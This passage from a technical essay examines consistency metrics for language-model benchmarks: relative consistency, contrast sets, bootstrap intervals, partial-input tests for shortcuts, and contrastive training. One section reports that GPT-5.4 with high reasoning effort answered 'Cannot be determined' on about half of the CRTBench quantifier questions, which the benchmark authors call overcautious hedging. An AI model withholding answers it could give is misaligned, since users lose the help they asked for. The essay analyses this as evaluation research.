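$$RC(c, a) = \frac{\sum_{c' \le c} m(c', a)}{\binom{2n}{a}}$$

where $c'$ runs over every possible number of consistent pairs up to the model's own.

Suppose a model correctly answers 8 of 10 items, which are grouped into 5 pairs. It has at least $8 - 5 = 3$ consistent pairs and at most 4.

- For 3 consistent pairs, $\binom{5}{3}\binom{2}{2}2^2 = 10 \times 1 \times 4 = 40$ arrangements.
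- For 4 consistent pairs, $\binom{5}{4}\binom{1}{0}2^0 = 5$ arrangements.

These add up to $\binom{10}{8} = 45$. A model with 3 consistent pairs has a relative consistency of $40/45 = 88.9\%$, the lowest possible score at this accuracy, and a model with 4 has 100%. The lowest score is this high because the formula counts ties in the model's favour, and on a small test most arrangements are ties.

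The paper's abstract defines the metric the other way round, as the chance that a model of the same accuracy would be more consistent than the one tested. By that definition, the two models would score 11.1% and 0%, and a low score would be good. The formula and all the paper's results use the version above, in which a high score is good.

### The contrast sets again

Johnson and Marasović applied relative consistency to four of the contrast sets from Gardner and colleagues, each with exactly two items per bundle. The four are the parsing pairs; ROPES; PERSPECTRUM, where a model decides whether an opinion supports or opposes a claim; and MC-TACO, which tests common sense about time, such as how often somebody is likely to drink. They calculated accuracy by averaging the scores on the original test set and the edited items. The independent prediction column shows accuracy squared.

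| Contrast set | Pairs | Accuracy (%) | Independent prediction (%) | Consistency (%) | Relative consistency (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parsing | 150 | 55.3 | 30.6 | 17.3 | about 0 |
| PERSPECTRUM | 217 | 88.0 | 77.4 | 78.8 | 97.6 |
| ROPES | 974 | 40.1 | 16.1 | 17.6 | 97.8 |
| MC-TACO | 646 | 26.0 | 6.8 | 8.0 | 95.2 |

The parser and the ROPES model have nearly the same consistency, but their relative consistency is at opposite ends of the scale. The parser's accuracy would normally lead us to expect a consistency much higher than 17.3%. Its accuracy and consistency together imply that it got exactly one sentence right in about 76% of the pairs, compared with 49% if its errors were independent. Gardner and colleagues explain the low consistency by saying that the parser attaches a phrase to the same word whatever the phrase contains, which would produce this pattern.

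The three high scores are less impressive. PERSPECTRUM's 97.6% reflects only about three more consistent pairs than expected under independence. For ROPES, the accuracy figure is uncertain, since Johnson and Marasović had to assume the model did as well on the pivots as on the rest of the original test set. That may be wrong, because Gill and colleagues later found one group of DROP pivots much harder than ordinary DROP questions. If the model's accuracy on the ROPES pivots was 50.0% instead of 47.7%, its relative consistency would be about 77%. If the pivots were harder, its relative consistency would be even closer to 100%. The ROPES consistency score also accepts near matches to the gold answer, while the accuracy figure requires exact matches, which probably inflates the relative score a bit.

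### When a better model scores lower

Johnson and Marasović also compare two imaginary models on 100 pairs. The second has higher accuracy and consistency but much lower relative consistency.

| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 65% | 75% |
| Pairs with both items right | 45 | 55 |
| Pairs with one item right | 40 | 40 |
| Pairs with neither right | 15 | 5 |
| Relative consistency | 93.0% | 37.1% |

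They regard Model 2 as the better choice in practice, but think the training that produced Model 1 has the stronger tendency towards consistent answers. I'd put less weight on this difference, because both models have 40 split pairs and differ only in that Model 2 gets ten pairs entirely right that Model 1 gets entirely wrong. Model 2's relative consistency is lower because a random arrangement would split about 46 pairs at Model 1's 65% accuracy and only 38 at Model 2's 75%, so 40 is fewer than expected for Model 1 and more than expected for Model 2.

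The difference could also be due to chance. If a model's correct answers fell at random, its relative consistency scores would be spread roughly evenly between 0% and 100%. At 65% accuracy on 100 pairs, it would have 45 or more consistent pairs about 15% of the time. If Model 2 had passed three more pairs with the same accuracy, its score would have been 89.4%.

This steepness arises because consistency varies little between most arrangements. At 75% accuracy, 100 pairs can include 50 to 75 consistent ones, but 97% of arrangements have between 53 and 60. The range that covers most arrangements narrows in percentage terms as the test grows, so a one-point surplus that means little on 100 pairs can push the score close to 100% on several thousand. Relative consistency therefore measures how surprising a surplus is. Readers also need the surplus's size, which is the observed consistency minus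 the prediction.

### Unequal difficulty and larger bundles

The counting formula treats every arrangement as equally likely, which assumes that all items are equally difficult. Johnson and Marasović acknowledge that they aren't. If the pairs differ in difficulty, and the model gets each item of pair $i$ right with probability $p_i$, the expected consistency is the average of $p_i^2$, which equals

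$$A^2 + \mathrm{Var}(p_i)$$

Suppose a model has a 95% chance of answering each item correctly in half the pairs and a 55% chance in the other half. Its accuracy is 75% and its expected consistency is 60.3%, compared with 56.3% if all the pairs were equally hard. On 1,000 pairs, this difference would give a relative consistency of almost 100%, even though the model's errors within each pair are independent. A high relative consistency may therefore result only from some passages being harder than others.

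Differences in difficulty within a pair have the opposite effect. On MC-TACO, the model got 38.0% of the original items right but only 14.0% of the edited ones, so its consistency could not have exceeded 14%, although the formula allows up to 26%. If the model's successes on the two versions were independent, the expected consistency would be 38.0% × 14.0%, or 5.3%, so the observed 8.0% is further above chance than it appears in the table. The parser's near-zero score is the most secure of the four, because variation in difficulty between pairs would have raised it.

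Estimating each item's difficulty is one way to improve the baseline. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (February 2026) does this for three benchmarks that don't use bundles. It fits a statistical model to the answers of 22 language models and separates the variation between questions from a model's inconsistency on the same question. Researchers could use such estimates to simulate a model with independent errors on items of realistic difficulty, then compare its bundle consistency with the real model's.

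Relative consistency also works for bundles of $k$ items, though the count is more complicated. After choosing the $c$ consistent bundles, we have to place the remaining $j = a - ck$ correct answers in the other $m = n - c$ bundles without filling any of them. The number of ways to do this is

$$\sum_{r}(-1)^r\binom{m}{r}\binom{(m-r)k}{j-rk}$$

The term with $r = 0$ counts every placement, and the later terms correct for those that fill one or more bundles.

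Johnson and Marasović advise against using bundles of more than two items in most cases, because one strongly related pair can raise the score for the whole bundle. In their CondaQA results, UnifiedQA-v2-Large with ordinary training had a relative consistency of 99.9% on the four-item bundles and 100% on the paraphrase pairs, but only 17.1% on the scope pairs and 10.1% on the affirmative pairs. The four-item score is close to the maximum, even though the model was less consistent than most random arrangements on the edits that usually change the answer. Scoring each kind of edit separately avoids this problem.

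Another option is to drop the all-or-nothing rule. *CAT* (2025) plots accuracy against the required level of consistency, from none to complete, so readers can see whether a model narrowly misses full consistency or falls well short of it.

### Intervals for a consistency score

A consistency score also depends on which bundles happen to be in the test. The usual way to express this uncertainty is a 95% confidence interval, and one simple method is the clustered bootstrap, which *Comparing dependent kappa coefficients obtained on multilevel data* sets out for measures of agreement. For bundles it works like this:

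1. Draw bundles at random from the test set, putting each one back after drawing it, until there are as many as in the original set.
2. Keep every item of each drawn bundle and calculate the score.
3. Repeat this thousands of times, and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the scores.

Drawing single items would break up the bundles and treat four versions of one passage as four unrelated pieces of evidence.

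Because each bundle either passes or fails, the standard error of bundle consistency is simply $\sqrt{C(1-C)/n}$, where $C$ is the consistency and $n$ is the number of independent bundles. UnifiedQA-v2-3B's consistency of 42.18% on 1,402 bundles has a standard error of 1.3 percentage points, which gives a 95% interval from about 39.6% to 44.8%. The predicted consistency of 28.8% is far below that range.

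However, CondaQA's bundles are not quite independent, since about two questions remain for each of its 700 passages. The safer procedure is to draw whole passages with all their bundles. *GYROval* (2026) gives a standard formula for how much this matters, the design effect:

$$1 + \rho(\bar{n} - 1)$$

Here $\bar{n}$ is the average number of observations per group and $\rho$ is the correlation within groups. The design effect multiplies the variance, and its square root multiplies the standard error. With two bundles per passage, the design effect is at most 2, so the interval would be at worst 38.5% to 45.8%.

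Allowing for shared passages increases the standard error of accuracy much more when each passage has many questions. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) calculated the standard error of Anthropic models' scores on DROP, which has about 16 questions per passage. It was 0.44 when treating the questions as independent and 1.34 when allowing for shared passages. On RACE-H, a set of reading exams with three or four questions per passage, allowing for shared passages increased the standard error by only 10%.

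Recent studies have adopted this approach. Chandrahas's *evalci* (2026) provides a software tool that resamples whole groups when items share a passage. In *What Proves You Wrong* (2026), resampling groups of related comparisons widened the intervals by 11% to 27% but did not change the ranking of the models. *Understanding Errors in LLM-Based Question Answering over Imperfect Tables* (2026) resamples source tables, but one of its comparisons has only 24 tables. According to guidance cited in *GYROval*, such methods tend to understate uncertainty when there are fewer than about 50 groups.

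The bootstrap is also unreliable on small tests. If a model passes none of 50 bundles, every resample also has a score of zero, and the interval runs from 0% to 0%. In simulations, Bowyer and colleagues found that bootstrap intervals were too narrow on tests of up to 100 items. They recommend a Bayesian method or the Wilson interval, a formula for proportions that gives 0% to 7% for 0 out of 50. Wilson intervals assume independent observations, so they suit bundle consistency when each bundle has its own passage. When several bundles share a passage, the only method that was reliable at every size they simulated was a Bayesian model with a separate success rate for each group.

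Some of the results come from too few bundles to support strong conclusions. Llama-3.3-70B scored 36.4% on the 44 bundles that Gill and colleagues generated, but the Wilson interval is 24% to 51%, which nearly includes the model's score on the human-written bundles.

Comparing two models requires a confidence interval for the difference between their scores. On CondaQA, the trained UnifiedQA-v2-3B beat the untrained 11-billion-parameter version by 2.2 points of bundle consistency. If the two scores came from separate sets of 1,402 bundles, the gap would need to be about 3.6 points to be distinguishable from chance. But the models answered the same questions, and Miller recommends analysing the difference on each question, since two models tend to do poorly on the same questions. For consistency, this means drawing the same bundles for both models in each resample. The interval is usually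 narrower, but calculating it requires the models' answers to each item, and most papers publish only the totals.

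## Does low consistency with high accuracy show that a model uses shortcuts?

A model whose consistency is far below what its accuracy predicts is probably making some systematic mistake, but the scores don't show which one. Low consistency is weak evidence that the model uses shortcuts, the usual suspicion, because several other problems produce the same scores. Experiments that hide part of the input or move a suspected cue provide stronger evidence.

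### The argument and its rivals

Suppose a model answers the original museum question correctly but fails the scope edit, in which the west wing stays shut and the east wing opens. The argument that it used the "not" rule goes like this:

1. The rule gives the right answer for the original passage.
2. The edit makes the rule's answer wrong.
3. A model that understood the passage would still answer correctly after the edit.
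4. The model got the original right and the edited version wrong.
5. Therefore, the model uses the rule.

Low consistency with high accuracy doesn't strictly show that a model uses a shortcut. A model that uses the shortcut will fail the edited version of a question, but a model that doesn't use it may fail too. Inferring the shortcut from the failure is the same mistake that CRTBench, the logic benchmark by Gu and Chen, tests for. In one of its questions, the premises are that if an animal is a dog, it is a mammal, and that this animal is a mammal. The model has to decide whether the animal must be a dog.

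The argument is therefore only as strong as the case against the other explanations. Each of these disputes a particular claim in it.

| Rival explanation | Claim it disputes | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| The edited item is harder | A model that understood would get it right | Have people answer both versions, or try an equally hard edit that doesn't break the rule |
| The gold answer is wrong or ambiguous | The model's answer is a mistake | Have several people answer the edited item |
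| The edited text is unnatural | A model that understood would get it right | Try an equally awkward edit that keeps the answer |
| The model slipped at random | The failure comes from a rule | See whether errors cluster on certain edits |
| The model refused to commit | The model gave the rule's answer | Sort the wrong answers by type |

The particular wrong answer a model gives can also help show whether it used a shortcut. A yes/no question has only one wrong answer apart from "Don't know", so we can learn little about the cause of a mistake. Open questions are more informative because a shortcut would produce one particular wrong answer out of many. In the football reports of Schlegel and colleagues, for example, models that failed usually gave the answer to the unaltered report, as we would expect from a model that skips the word "almost".

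### 98.9% accuracy and 60.3% consistency

CRTBench, published in July 2026, has 350 bundles, each with a base question and four rewrites. OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini answered 98.9% of the base questions correctly but passed only 60.3% of the bundles. The bundles consist of short logic questions rather than questions about passages.

The table shows results in percent. Each of the last four columns gives the share of bundles in which a model correctly answered both the base question and that column's rewrite.

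| Model | Base accuracy | Bundle consistency | Contrapositive | Double negation | Negation flip | Passive voice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 98.9 | 60.3 | 72.4 | 84.6 | 94.6 | 98.7 |
| GPT-5.4-mini, high reasoning effort | 96.0 | 85.4 | 94.5 | 92.3 | 94.0 | 98.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.9 | 86.6 | 93.8 | 93.1 | 98.6 | 98.7 |
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning effort | 92.9 | 86.6 | 93.4 | 95.4 | 92.3 | 99.0 |
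| o4-mini | 98.6 | 96.9 | 98.6 | 98.0 | 99.1 | 99.7 |

The contrapositive reverses the rule and negates both parts, as in "If the ground is not wet, then it is not raining". A negation flip turns the question into its opposite, and the passive-voice rewrites change only the style.

The gap between 98.9% base accuracy and 60.3% consistency is misleading because base accuracy covers only one question in five. GPT-5.4-mini got 346 of the 350 base questions right. Counting the rewrites, it got at least 1,583 of all 1,750 questions right, or 90.5%. (The true figure could be up to 91.4%, since the published results leave out any rewrite that the model got right after missing the base question.) If errors were independent, a model with 90.5% accuracy would pass $0.905^5 \approx 61\%$ of the bundles, which is very close to GPT-5.4-mini's 60.3%. So the model is not unusually inconsistent for its accuracy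 over all five questions, but it is much worse at some rewrites than at the base questions.

The published percentages also imply that in at least 123 of the 139 bundles that GPT-5.4-mini failed, it answered the base question correctly and missed only one rewrite.

### Which explanation fits?

Random slips can't explain most of this. They would affect all the rewrites about equally, but GPT-5.4-mini failed about 80 of 290 contrapositive pairs and only 4 of 300 passive ones. Uncertainty is a more plausible cause, since an unsure model may answer differently from one version to the next without following any rule. Wu, Jiang and Aragam (2026), in *Is This Your Final Answer?*, found that answers were more likely to be correct if they stayed the same when an irrelevant sentence preceded the question. Their stability score ranked a correct answer above a wrong one about 92% of the time on arithmetic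 problems, but only 60% of the time on statistics questions.

Difficulty probably explains part of the failure on contrapositives. If the rule says that rain makes the ground wet and it is raining, the conclusion follows directly. If the rule instead says that dry ground means no rain, the reader has to reason that the ground can't be dry, because it is raining. High reasoning effort raised GPT-5.4-mini's contrapositive score from 72.4% to 94.5%, as we would expect if the model had the ability but needed more reasoning steps. However, prompting it to think step by step raised bundle consistency by only 1.4 points. Gu and Chen don't report how people do on the rewrites, so it's unclear how much harder they are.

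Some of the rewrites are also awkward. One asks, "Is it NOT the case that it is NOT true that cats are mammals?" Another, labelled a contrapositive, asks whether someone claiming that cats are not mammals would be incorrect, although the base question contains no if-then statement to reverse and negate. Gu and Chen checked every bundle by hand and corrected faulty ones, but they did not measure agreement between independent judges. They advise caution about how natural the wording is.

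A few gold answers are open to dispute too. The gold answer to "Is the ground not wet?" is "No" when the ground is wet. But in everyday English, "Yes" can mean "Yes, it is wet", so if a model must reply in one word, its "Yes" is ambiguous.

GPT-5.4-mini may still be using a shortcut, but probably not one that depends on the exact wording of the base question, because that would have failed on the passive rewrites, which the model nearly always got right. It could instead be answering "Yes" if the question repeats the second half of the "if" sentence. This rule works when the sentence ends with "the ground is wet" and fails when it ends with "it is not raining", so it would produce the same scores as simply finding the contrapositive hard. Gu and Chen mention shallow heuristics as one possibility but don't test for any, so there is no direct evidence that a shortcut solves the base questions.

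### A collapse caused by refusing to commit

GPT-5.4, the larger model, had the same bundle consistency with and without high reasoning effort, 86.6%. The unchanged total hides large changes in both directions:

| Type of reasoning | Consistency without reasoning (%) | Consistency with high reasoning effort (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Nested negation | 50 | 94 |
| Conditional fallacies | 84 | 98 |
| Propositional logic | 86 | 100 |
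| Syllogisms | 94 | 94 |
| De Morgan's laws | 100 | 100 |
| Multi-step inference | 100 | 100 |
| Quantifiers ("all", "some") | 92 | 20 |

With high reasoning effort, GPT-5.4 had a base accuracy of 92.9% over the whole benchmark but passed only 10 of the 50 quantifier bundles. These scores alone might suggest that the model used a shortcut, having learned some pattern in the base questions that the rewrites broke.

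GPT-5.4's wrong answers on the 250 quantifier questions suggest a cause other than shortcuts. It answered 131 correctly and "Cannot be determined" on the other 119, so it never said "Yes" when the gold answer was "No", or the reverse. A model that matched words or counted negations would normally give some definite wrong answers. Without reasoning, the same model got 245 right and answered "Cannot be determined" only five times.

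GPT-5.4 also refused 24 of the original (base) questions, so it answered only about half of the quantifier base questions correctly. Its high overall accuracy came from the other six categories. Without the quantifier bundles, high reasoning effort would have raised its consistency from 85.7% to 97.7%.

Gu and Chen describe the refusals as overcautious hedging and report that the model often treated valid inferences involving "all" and "some" as undetermined. Some of these refusals may have been correct. In modern logic, if there are no unicorns, "All unicorns have horns" is true and "Some unicorns have horns" is false. If any gold answers assume that "all" implies "some", "Cannot be determined" could be a defensible answer to those questions. The paper doesn't include an example of a quantifier bundle, so this is a guess. Either way, reporting refusals separately from wrong answers would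 have made the cause of the collapse obvious.

### Hiding part of the input

A partial-input test looks for shortcuts directly by removing information that a reader needs and checking whether a model still succeeds. In *How Much Reading Does Reading Comprehension Require?*, Kaushik and Lipton (2018) trained models on altered versions of five datasets. They either shuffled the questions among the passages, so that a model could learn only from the passage, or replaced the passages with random text, so that it could learn only from the question.

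| Dataset | Score measured | Full input (%) | Question only (%) | Passage only (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Children's Book Test, missing verbs | Accuracy | 52.5 | 55.7 | 36.0 |
| Children's Book Test, missing names | Accuracy | 74.9 | 50.6 | 40.8 |
| Who-did-What | Accuracy | 67.0 | 41.8 | 52.2 |
| CNN | Accuracy | 77.8 | 25.6 | 38.3 |
| SQuAD | F1 | 79.1 | 4.0 | 14.8 |

In the Children's Book Test, a model fills in a word missing from a sentence, using the 20 sentences before it. When the missing word was a verb, the model did slightly better without those 20 sentences. On Who-did-What, a model that never saw the question got more than half the answers right, perhaps because it had memorised facts about the people in the news stories. The CNN dataset replaces names with codes, which may be why models given only part of the input score lower on it.

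These results show that a dataset can reward a model for ignoring part of the input, but not that a model given the whole input does ignore part of it. *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't* (Srikanth and Rudinger, 2022) tested whether models do so in natural language inference (NLI). RoBERTa reached 91% accuracy on SNLI with both sentences and 70% with only the second, so many of the labels could be predicted from the second sentence alone.

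They then took pairs that simple models could solve and rewrote the first sentence so that the label changed. In one pair, the first sentence says that a girl is walking an ox through a green field, and the second says that she is riding her ox in a desert, which is a contradiction. In the rewritten version, the ox carries her through the Sahara, so the second sentence is true. A model that used only the second sentence would repeat its old answer and be wrong.

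RoBERTa got about 73% of the 300 rewritten SNLI pairs right, so it was using the first sentence most of the time, though perhaps not always. The paper describes its accuracy as consistently above 70%, but it was only 42% on pairs whose label changed from "neutral" to "entailment". *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) extends this kind of test to more tasks and reaches a less optimistic conclusion, that models given the full input may still rely on cues in part of it, depending on the task and the data.

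A model's low accuracy on partial inputs doesn't show that a dataset is free of shortcuts. *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber, 2019) demonstrated this by adding one code word to each sentence of every SNLI pair. The words revealed the label only in combination, so they didn't help a model that saw one sentence, but a model that saw both could get every label right from the code words alone.

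They found that the same problem occurs naturally in SNLI. A model that saw only the second sentence scored 70.1%, and adding the last noun of the first sentence raised this to 74.6%. For example, the noun "camera" helped the model label "The young boy is crying" a contradiction, because children in photo captions that mention a camera are usually smiling. SQuAD's low scores in the table therefore don't rule out the word-matching shortcut in the geology example, because that shortcut needs both the question and the passage.

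### Partial-input tests on current models

Large language models can sometimes use knowledge from their training to answer questions without the passage. In *Natural Context Drift Undermines the Natural Language Understanding of Large Language Models* (2025), four open-weight OLMo models were tested without the passage and correctly answered 2% to 6% of SQuAD questions and 36% to 61% of BoolQ questions. Guessing explains much of the difference, since BoolQ's answers are all "Yes" or "No". A yes/no test like CondaQA therefore needs a question-only baseline, which Ravichander and colleagues ran.

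Multiple-choice questions can leak answers through their options. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) reports that a model scored 51% on MMMU Pro, a benchmark of ten-option questions about images, without seeing the image or the question. The paper adds that a model does not necessarily use such cues when it has the full input.

A model that answers correctly without seeing the question may not be using a shortcut. Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025), in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, gave 12 models only the answer options. GPT-5 got 55.7% right on ARC, a set of school science questions. They also read 180 reasoning traces from three models and sorted the strategies. Some were shallow, such as choosing 1.5 because it was the "messiest" number. More often, the models recalled facts, ruled out false options or tried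 to infer the missing question. When a model reached the right answer, the question it inferred matched the real one 83% of the time, compared with 9% when it was wrong.

Inferring a question from its answer options takes knowledge of the subject, which is what ARC is meant to test. *BenchMarker* (2026), a tool for checking benchmarks, therefore reports a shortcut only if models find the answer from the options and the question they infer doesn't match the original. This method works only if the models' written reasoning accurately reflects how they reached their answers. Balepur and colleagues treat their reasoning traces as tentative evidence, even though the traces passed three standard checks.

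### Removing one of the facts

For multi-hop questions, the most direct test for shortcuts is to remove one of the facts that the question requires. *Is Multihop QA in DiRe Condition?* (Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) gives an example that requires finding the year the Cold War started, 1947, and then the country that became independent that year, India. If only one sentence mentions a country gaining independence at a stated time, a model can answer "India" without looking up the Cold War. Trivedi and colleagues call this disconnected reasoning, because the model never connects the two facts.

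Their test uses the model's own answers. Let $C$ be the full set of paragraphs, and $f_1$ and $f_2$ the two that the question requires. The model answers once from $C$ without $f_1$ and once from $C$ without $f_2$, giving answers $a_1$ and $a_2$ with confidence $s(a_1)$ and $s(a_2)$. The model could have reached the gold answer $A$ by disconnected reasoning if

$$A = \arg\max_{a \in \{a_1, a_2\}} s(a)$$

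The model's more confident answer is right even though the model never had both facts at once. For each question, the amount credited to disconnected reasoning is the lower of this score and the model's ordinary score.

XLNet, a 2019 language model, had an F1 of 71.9 on HotpotQA. Only 17.5 points of this required both facts, about the same as for a much simpler 2018 model, so nearly all the progress between the two could have come from better disconnected reasoning, which uses the facts without connecting them. A version of XLNet that could read only one paragraph at a time served as a check on the test. It scored almost the same on the test as on the original questions, as it should, because it could not connect facts from different paragraphs.

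However, the test would also penalise a model that already knew when the Cold War started, even if it connected the two facts properly. This matters much more for current models, which know a great deal of what is in Wikipedia.

Tao, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *REALHOP*, ran a similar test on DeepSeek V4 Flash, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Qwen 3.7 Max. For questions that a model had answered correctly, they deleted the evidence for one step and measured how often the model then failed, which they call the behavioral necessity rate. As a control, they deleted a similar amount of irrelevant text. The table shows averages over the three models.

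| Dataset | Accuracy, full text (%) | Accuracy, irrelevant text deleted (%) | Accuracy, one step's evidence deleted (%) | Behavioral necessity rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 81.2 | 81.5 | 69.7 | 16.6 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 88.6 | 89.1 | 74.5 | 17.0 |
| MuSiQue | 87.4 | 87.3 | 65.4 | 27.4 |

On HotpotQA, the models still gave the right answer in about five out of six cases after the deletion of evidence that the question supposedly required. They may have remembered the answer, found it elsewhere in the text or used a surface cue, and this test doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

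Tao and colleagues then rebuilt 790 MuSiQue questions with invented names and added complete chains of facts leading to wrong answers. In one example, Evan Hale's son wrote a manuscript now in one museum, and his nephew wrote one now in another. A model that looks only for a manuscript in a museum can't tell which answer is right. The necessity rate rose from 27.4% to 94.4%, while the three models still answered 68.5% to 83.5% of the rebuilt questions correctly. They could evidently follow the intended steps when nothing else worked, so even if they used shortcuts on the original questions, that is weak evidence that they lacked the ability.

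On a smaller set of 73 questions, inventing the names and rewriting the evidence raised the rate from 23.3% to 57.9% before the researchers added any false trails. Memory probably accounts for part of that rise. *MemoReason* (2026) found that recent models do much worse on fictitious versions of factual questions, but that direct recall of the answer is not the main reason.

Between 64% and 70% of the models' mistakes on the rebuilt questions exactly matched the answer at the end of a planned false trail. This is much better evidence of a specific fault, such as overlooking the difference between a son and a nephew, than a lower score would be. Tao and colleagues similarly argue that when harder distractors of any kind reduce accuracy, the drop doesn't show that the remaining correct answers depended on every step.

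### Moving a known cue

The clearest evidence that a model uses a shortcut comes from changing only the cue it may rely on. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (Xu and Gao, 2026) examines a benchmark in which a model reads a 30-step log of an AI agent's work and names the step where the agent went wrong. The benchmark's creators inserted the errors, and as a side effect the agent's written reasoning stopped right after the faulty step in 310 of 311 logs. A program that chose the last step with any written reasoning was therefore right 99.7% of the time.

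Xu and Gao trained two small Qwen models on the benchmark's labels. Both scored at least 99.7%, while GPT-4.1 scored 58.8% without this training. The researchers then filled the empty steps after the error with plausible reasoning, which moved the cue but not the error. The table shows how many points of accuracy each model lost.

| Model | Trained on the benchmark's labels? | Accuracy lost (points) |
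|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, two training runs | Yes | 97.7 and 99.0 |
| Qwen3-8B, two training runs | Yes | 35.7 and 30.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | No | 4.5 |
| GPT-4.1 | No | 4.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | No | 9.0 |
| Classifier that can't see where the reasoning stops | Yes | 9.0 |

The last row is a check on whether scores fell because the edited logs are harder or less natural. The classifier couldn't use the cue, so its 9-point loss must come from the added text. The trained Qwen models lost far more, probably because of the cue.

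Surprisingly, the trained models moved their answer to the new end of the reasoning in at most 8.4% of cases. They mostly named other steps after the error. A test that counted only answers that followed the cue would have missed that the models depended on it.

How strongly a low consistency score suggests a shortcut depends partly on whether the model was trained on the dataset. A model can learn the habits of a benchmark's writers only by seeing their work, so when a model trained on a dataset fails its edited items, it is reasonable to suspect a shortcut specific to that dataset. Such a shortcut is less likely in a model that receives only a prompt, unless the benchmark was in its training data or the cue works across many datasets.

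A model's own explanation is an unreliable guide to whether it used a cue, because a cue it doesn't mention may still have determined its answer. *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering* (2026) planted misleading statements in medical questions and checked whether the models mentioned them. The models did so far more often in their reasoning traces than in their final responses. They were less likely to mention cues that simply asserted an answer than cues that gave false evidence.

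### Consistent answers from the wrong rule

High consistency doesn't rule out a shortcut, since a bundle can expose only the rules that its edits break. CRTBench has a simple example. Suppose a model counts the negations in the question, and answers "Yes" if the number is even and "No" if it is odd. It would pass the whole bundle about rain:

| Question | Negations | Rule's answer | Gold answer |
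|---|---|---|---|
| Is the ground wet? | 0 | Yes | Yes |
| Is the ground wet? (after the rule stated backwards) | 0 | Yes | Yes |
| Is it not the case that the ground is not wet? | 2 | Yes | Yes |
| Is the ground not wet? | 1 | No | No |
| Is the ground made wet? | 0 | Yes | Yes |

A model using this rule would not need to read the statements about rain. It would fail the bundle about the mammal that may not be a dog, because the answer to that base question is "No". A benchmark can therefore make the rule fail by including enough base questions with the answer "No", but not by adding more rewrites of this kind to "Yes" questions.

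The edits can also create a shortcut. *ChainCheck* (Han, Kang and colleagues, 2026) examines tests in which a model decides whether a set of passages contains every link needed to answer a question. Researchers often make the incomplete sets by changing a name. If one passage says who directed a film and another gives the director's birthplace, changing the director's name in the second passage breaks the chain, but it can also make the passage read oddly.

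Han and colleagues built a scorer that rates how probable each passage's wording is and never compares the passages. It ranked the complete set of passages above the broken one in 99.7% of 2,214 pairs from HotpotQA. It would therefore look almost perfectly consistent on these pairs without following any chain of reasoning.

To fix this, they add a third version that replaces the old name with the new one in both passages, so the text changes but the chain stays intact. On 324 such cases from MuSiQue, the systems trained to detect broken chains ranked the original above this harmless edit 81% to 94% of the time. A system that responded only to the chain would do so about half the time. On another dataset, the same systems also responded strongly to broken chains, so sensitivity to edits didn't fully explain their behavior.

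CondaQA's paraphrase edits serve a similar purpose, since they change the text but not the answer. Ravichander and colleagues' classifier had little success identifying the edited passages, so detecting edits is probably not a very helpful shortcut on CondaQA.

A model that often chooses the same answer letter can seem to resist hints that name any other letter. In *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) planted hints such as "I believe the answer is B" in multiple-choice questions. One of the small models they had trained to ignore hints chose option D for 54% of the questions without a hint. They therefore used a stricter count, which treated every wrong answer as following the hint and left out questions whose correct answer was the letter the model chose most often. By that count, training had removed only 18% of the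 hint-following when the hint came just after the options, and 10% when it came at the end of the prompt.

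## Can training raise consistency?

Training on related items can raise bundle consistency by more than ten points, at least on items edited in the same way as the training data. A gain limited to such items is less useful, because the model may have learned those particular edits rather than how to read. Few studies check for this directly.

### What ordinary training misses

Standard training, called maximum likelihood estimation, takes one question at a time and raises the probability that the model gives to the gold answer. For a question $q$ (with its passage) and gold answer $a$, it maximises

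$$\log \frac{\psi(q, a)}{\sum_{c} \psi(q, c)}$$

where $\psi$ is the model's score for a question and answer together, and $c$ runs over all possible answers.

Dua, Dasigi and colleagues (2021), in *Learning with Instance Bundles for Reading Comprehension*, give an example about two plant genera, Marsilea, which has about 65 species, and Brabejum, which has one. One question asks which genus has more species, and the other asks which has less. The model can improve on the first question by favouring "Marsilea" whatever the question says. Training on the second question, perhaps thousands of examples later, then pushes it back towards "Brabejum". To do well on both, the model must notice "more" and "less", but it never has to compare the two questions directly, so Dua and colleagues call the signal weak and indirect. If the training data contain only one of the questions, the signal is absent.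 A model trained that way gave an answer roughly the same probability for both questions.

### Comparing items within a bundle

Contrastive estimation makes the comparison explicit by measuring the correct pairing of question and answer against wrong pairings from the same bundle $B$. One version compares the gold answer with the other answers in the bundle, and another compares the gold question with the other questions:

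$$\log \frac{\psi(q, a)}{\sum_{a' \in B} \psi(q, a')} \qquad\qquad \log \frac{\psi(q, a)}{\sum_{q' \in B} \psi(q', a)}$$

Suppose a model ignores "more" and "less", and gives "Marsilea" a score of 0.6 and "Brabejum" 0.3 on both questions. In the first version, the fraction is 0.6/0.9, or 0.67, for the "more" question and 0.3/0.9, or 0.33, for the "less" question. In the second version, both fractions are 0.5, and they would stay at 0.5 if the model raised its score for "Marsilea" to 0.9 on both questions. The model can improve only by scoring "Marsilea" higher for "more" than for "less".

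Contrastive estimation does badly on its own because it does nothing to discourage the many wrong answers outside the bundle. Dua and colleagues therefore add it to the ordinary objective:

$$\alpha_1 L_{\text{ordinary}} + \alpha_2 L_{\text{contrastive}}$$

They set both weights to 1 and continued training a T5-large model that had already been trained in the ordinary way. In the existing ROPES data, they found pairs of nearly identical questions with different answers. HotpotQA has few such pairs, so they used a program to alter its comparison questions by swapping words such as "more" and "less", negating the verb, or exchanging the two things compared. The table shows development-set results for the second version of the objective, which usually did best. Unlikelihood training, a rival method, lowers the probability of each wrong answer separately.

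| Training | HotpotQA comparisons: accuracy (%) | HotpotQA comparisons: consistency (%) | ROPES: accuracy (%) | ROPES: consistency (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 81.8 | 51.2 | 65.7 | 52.1 |
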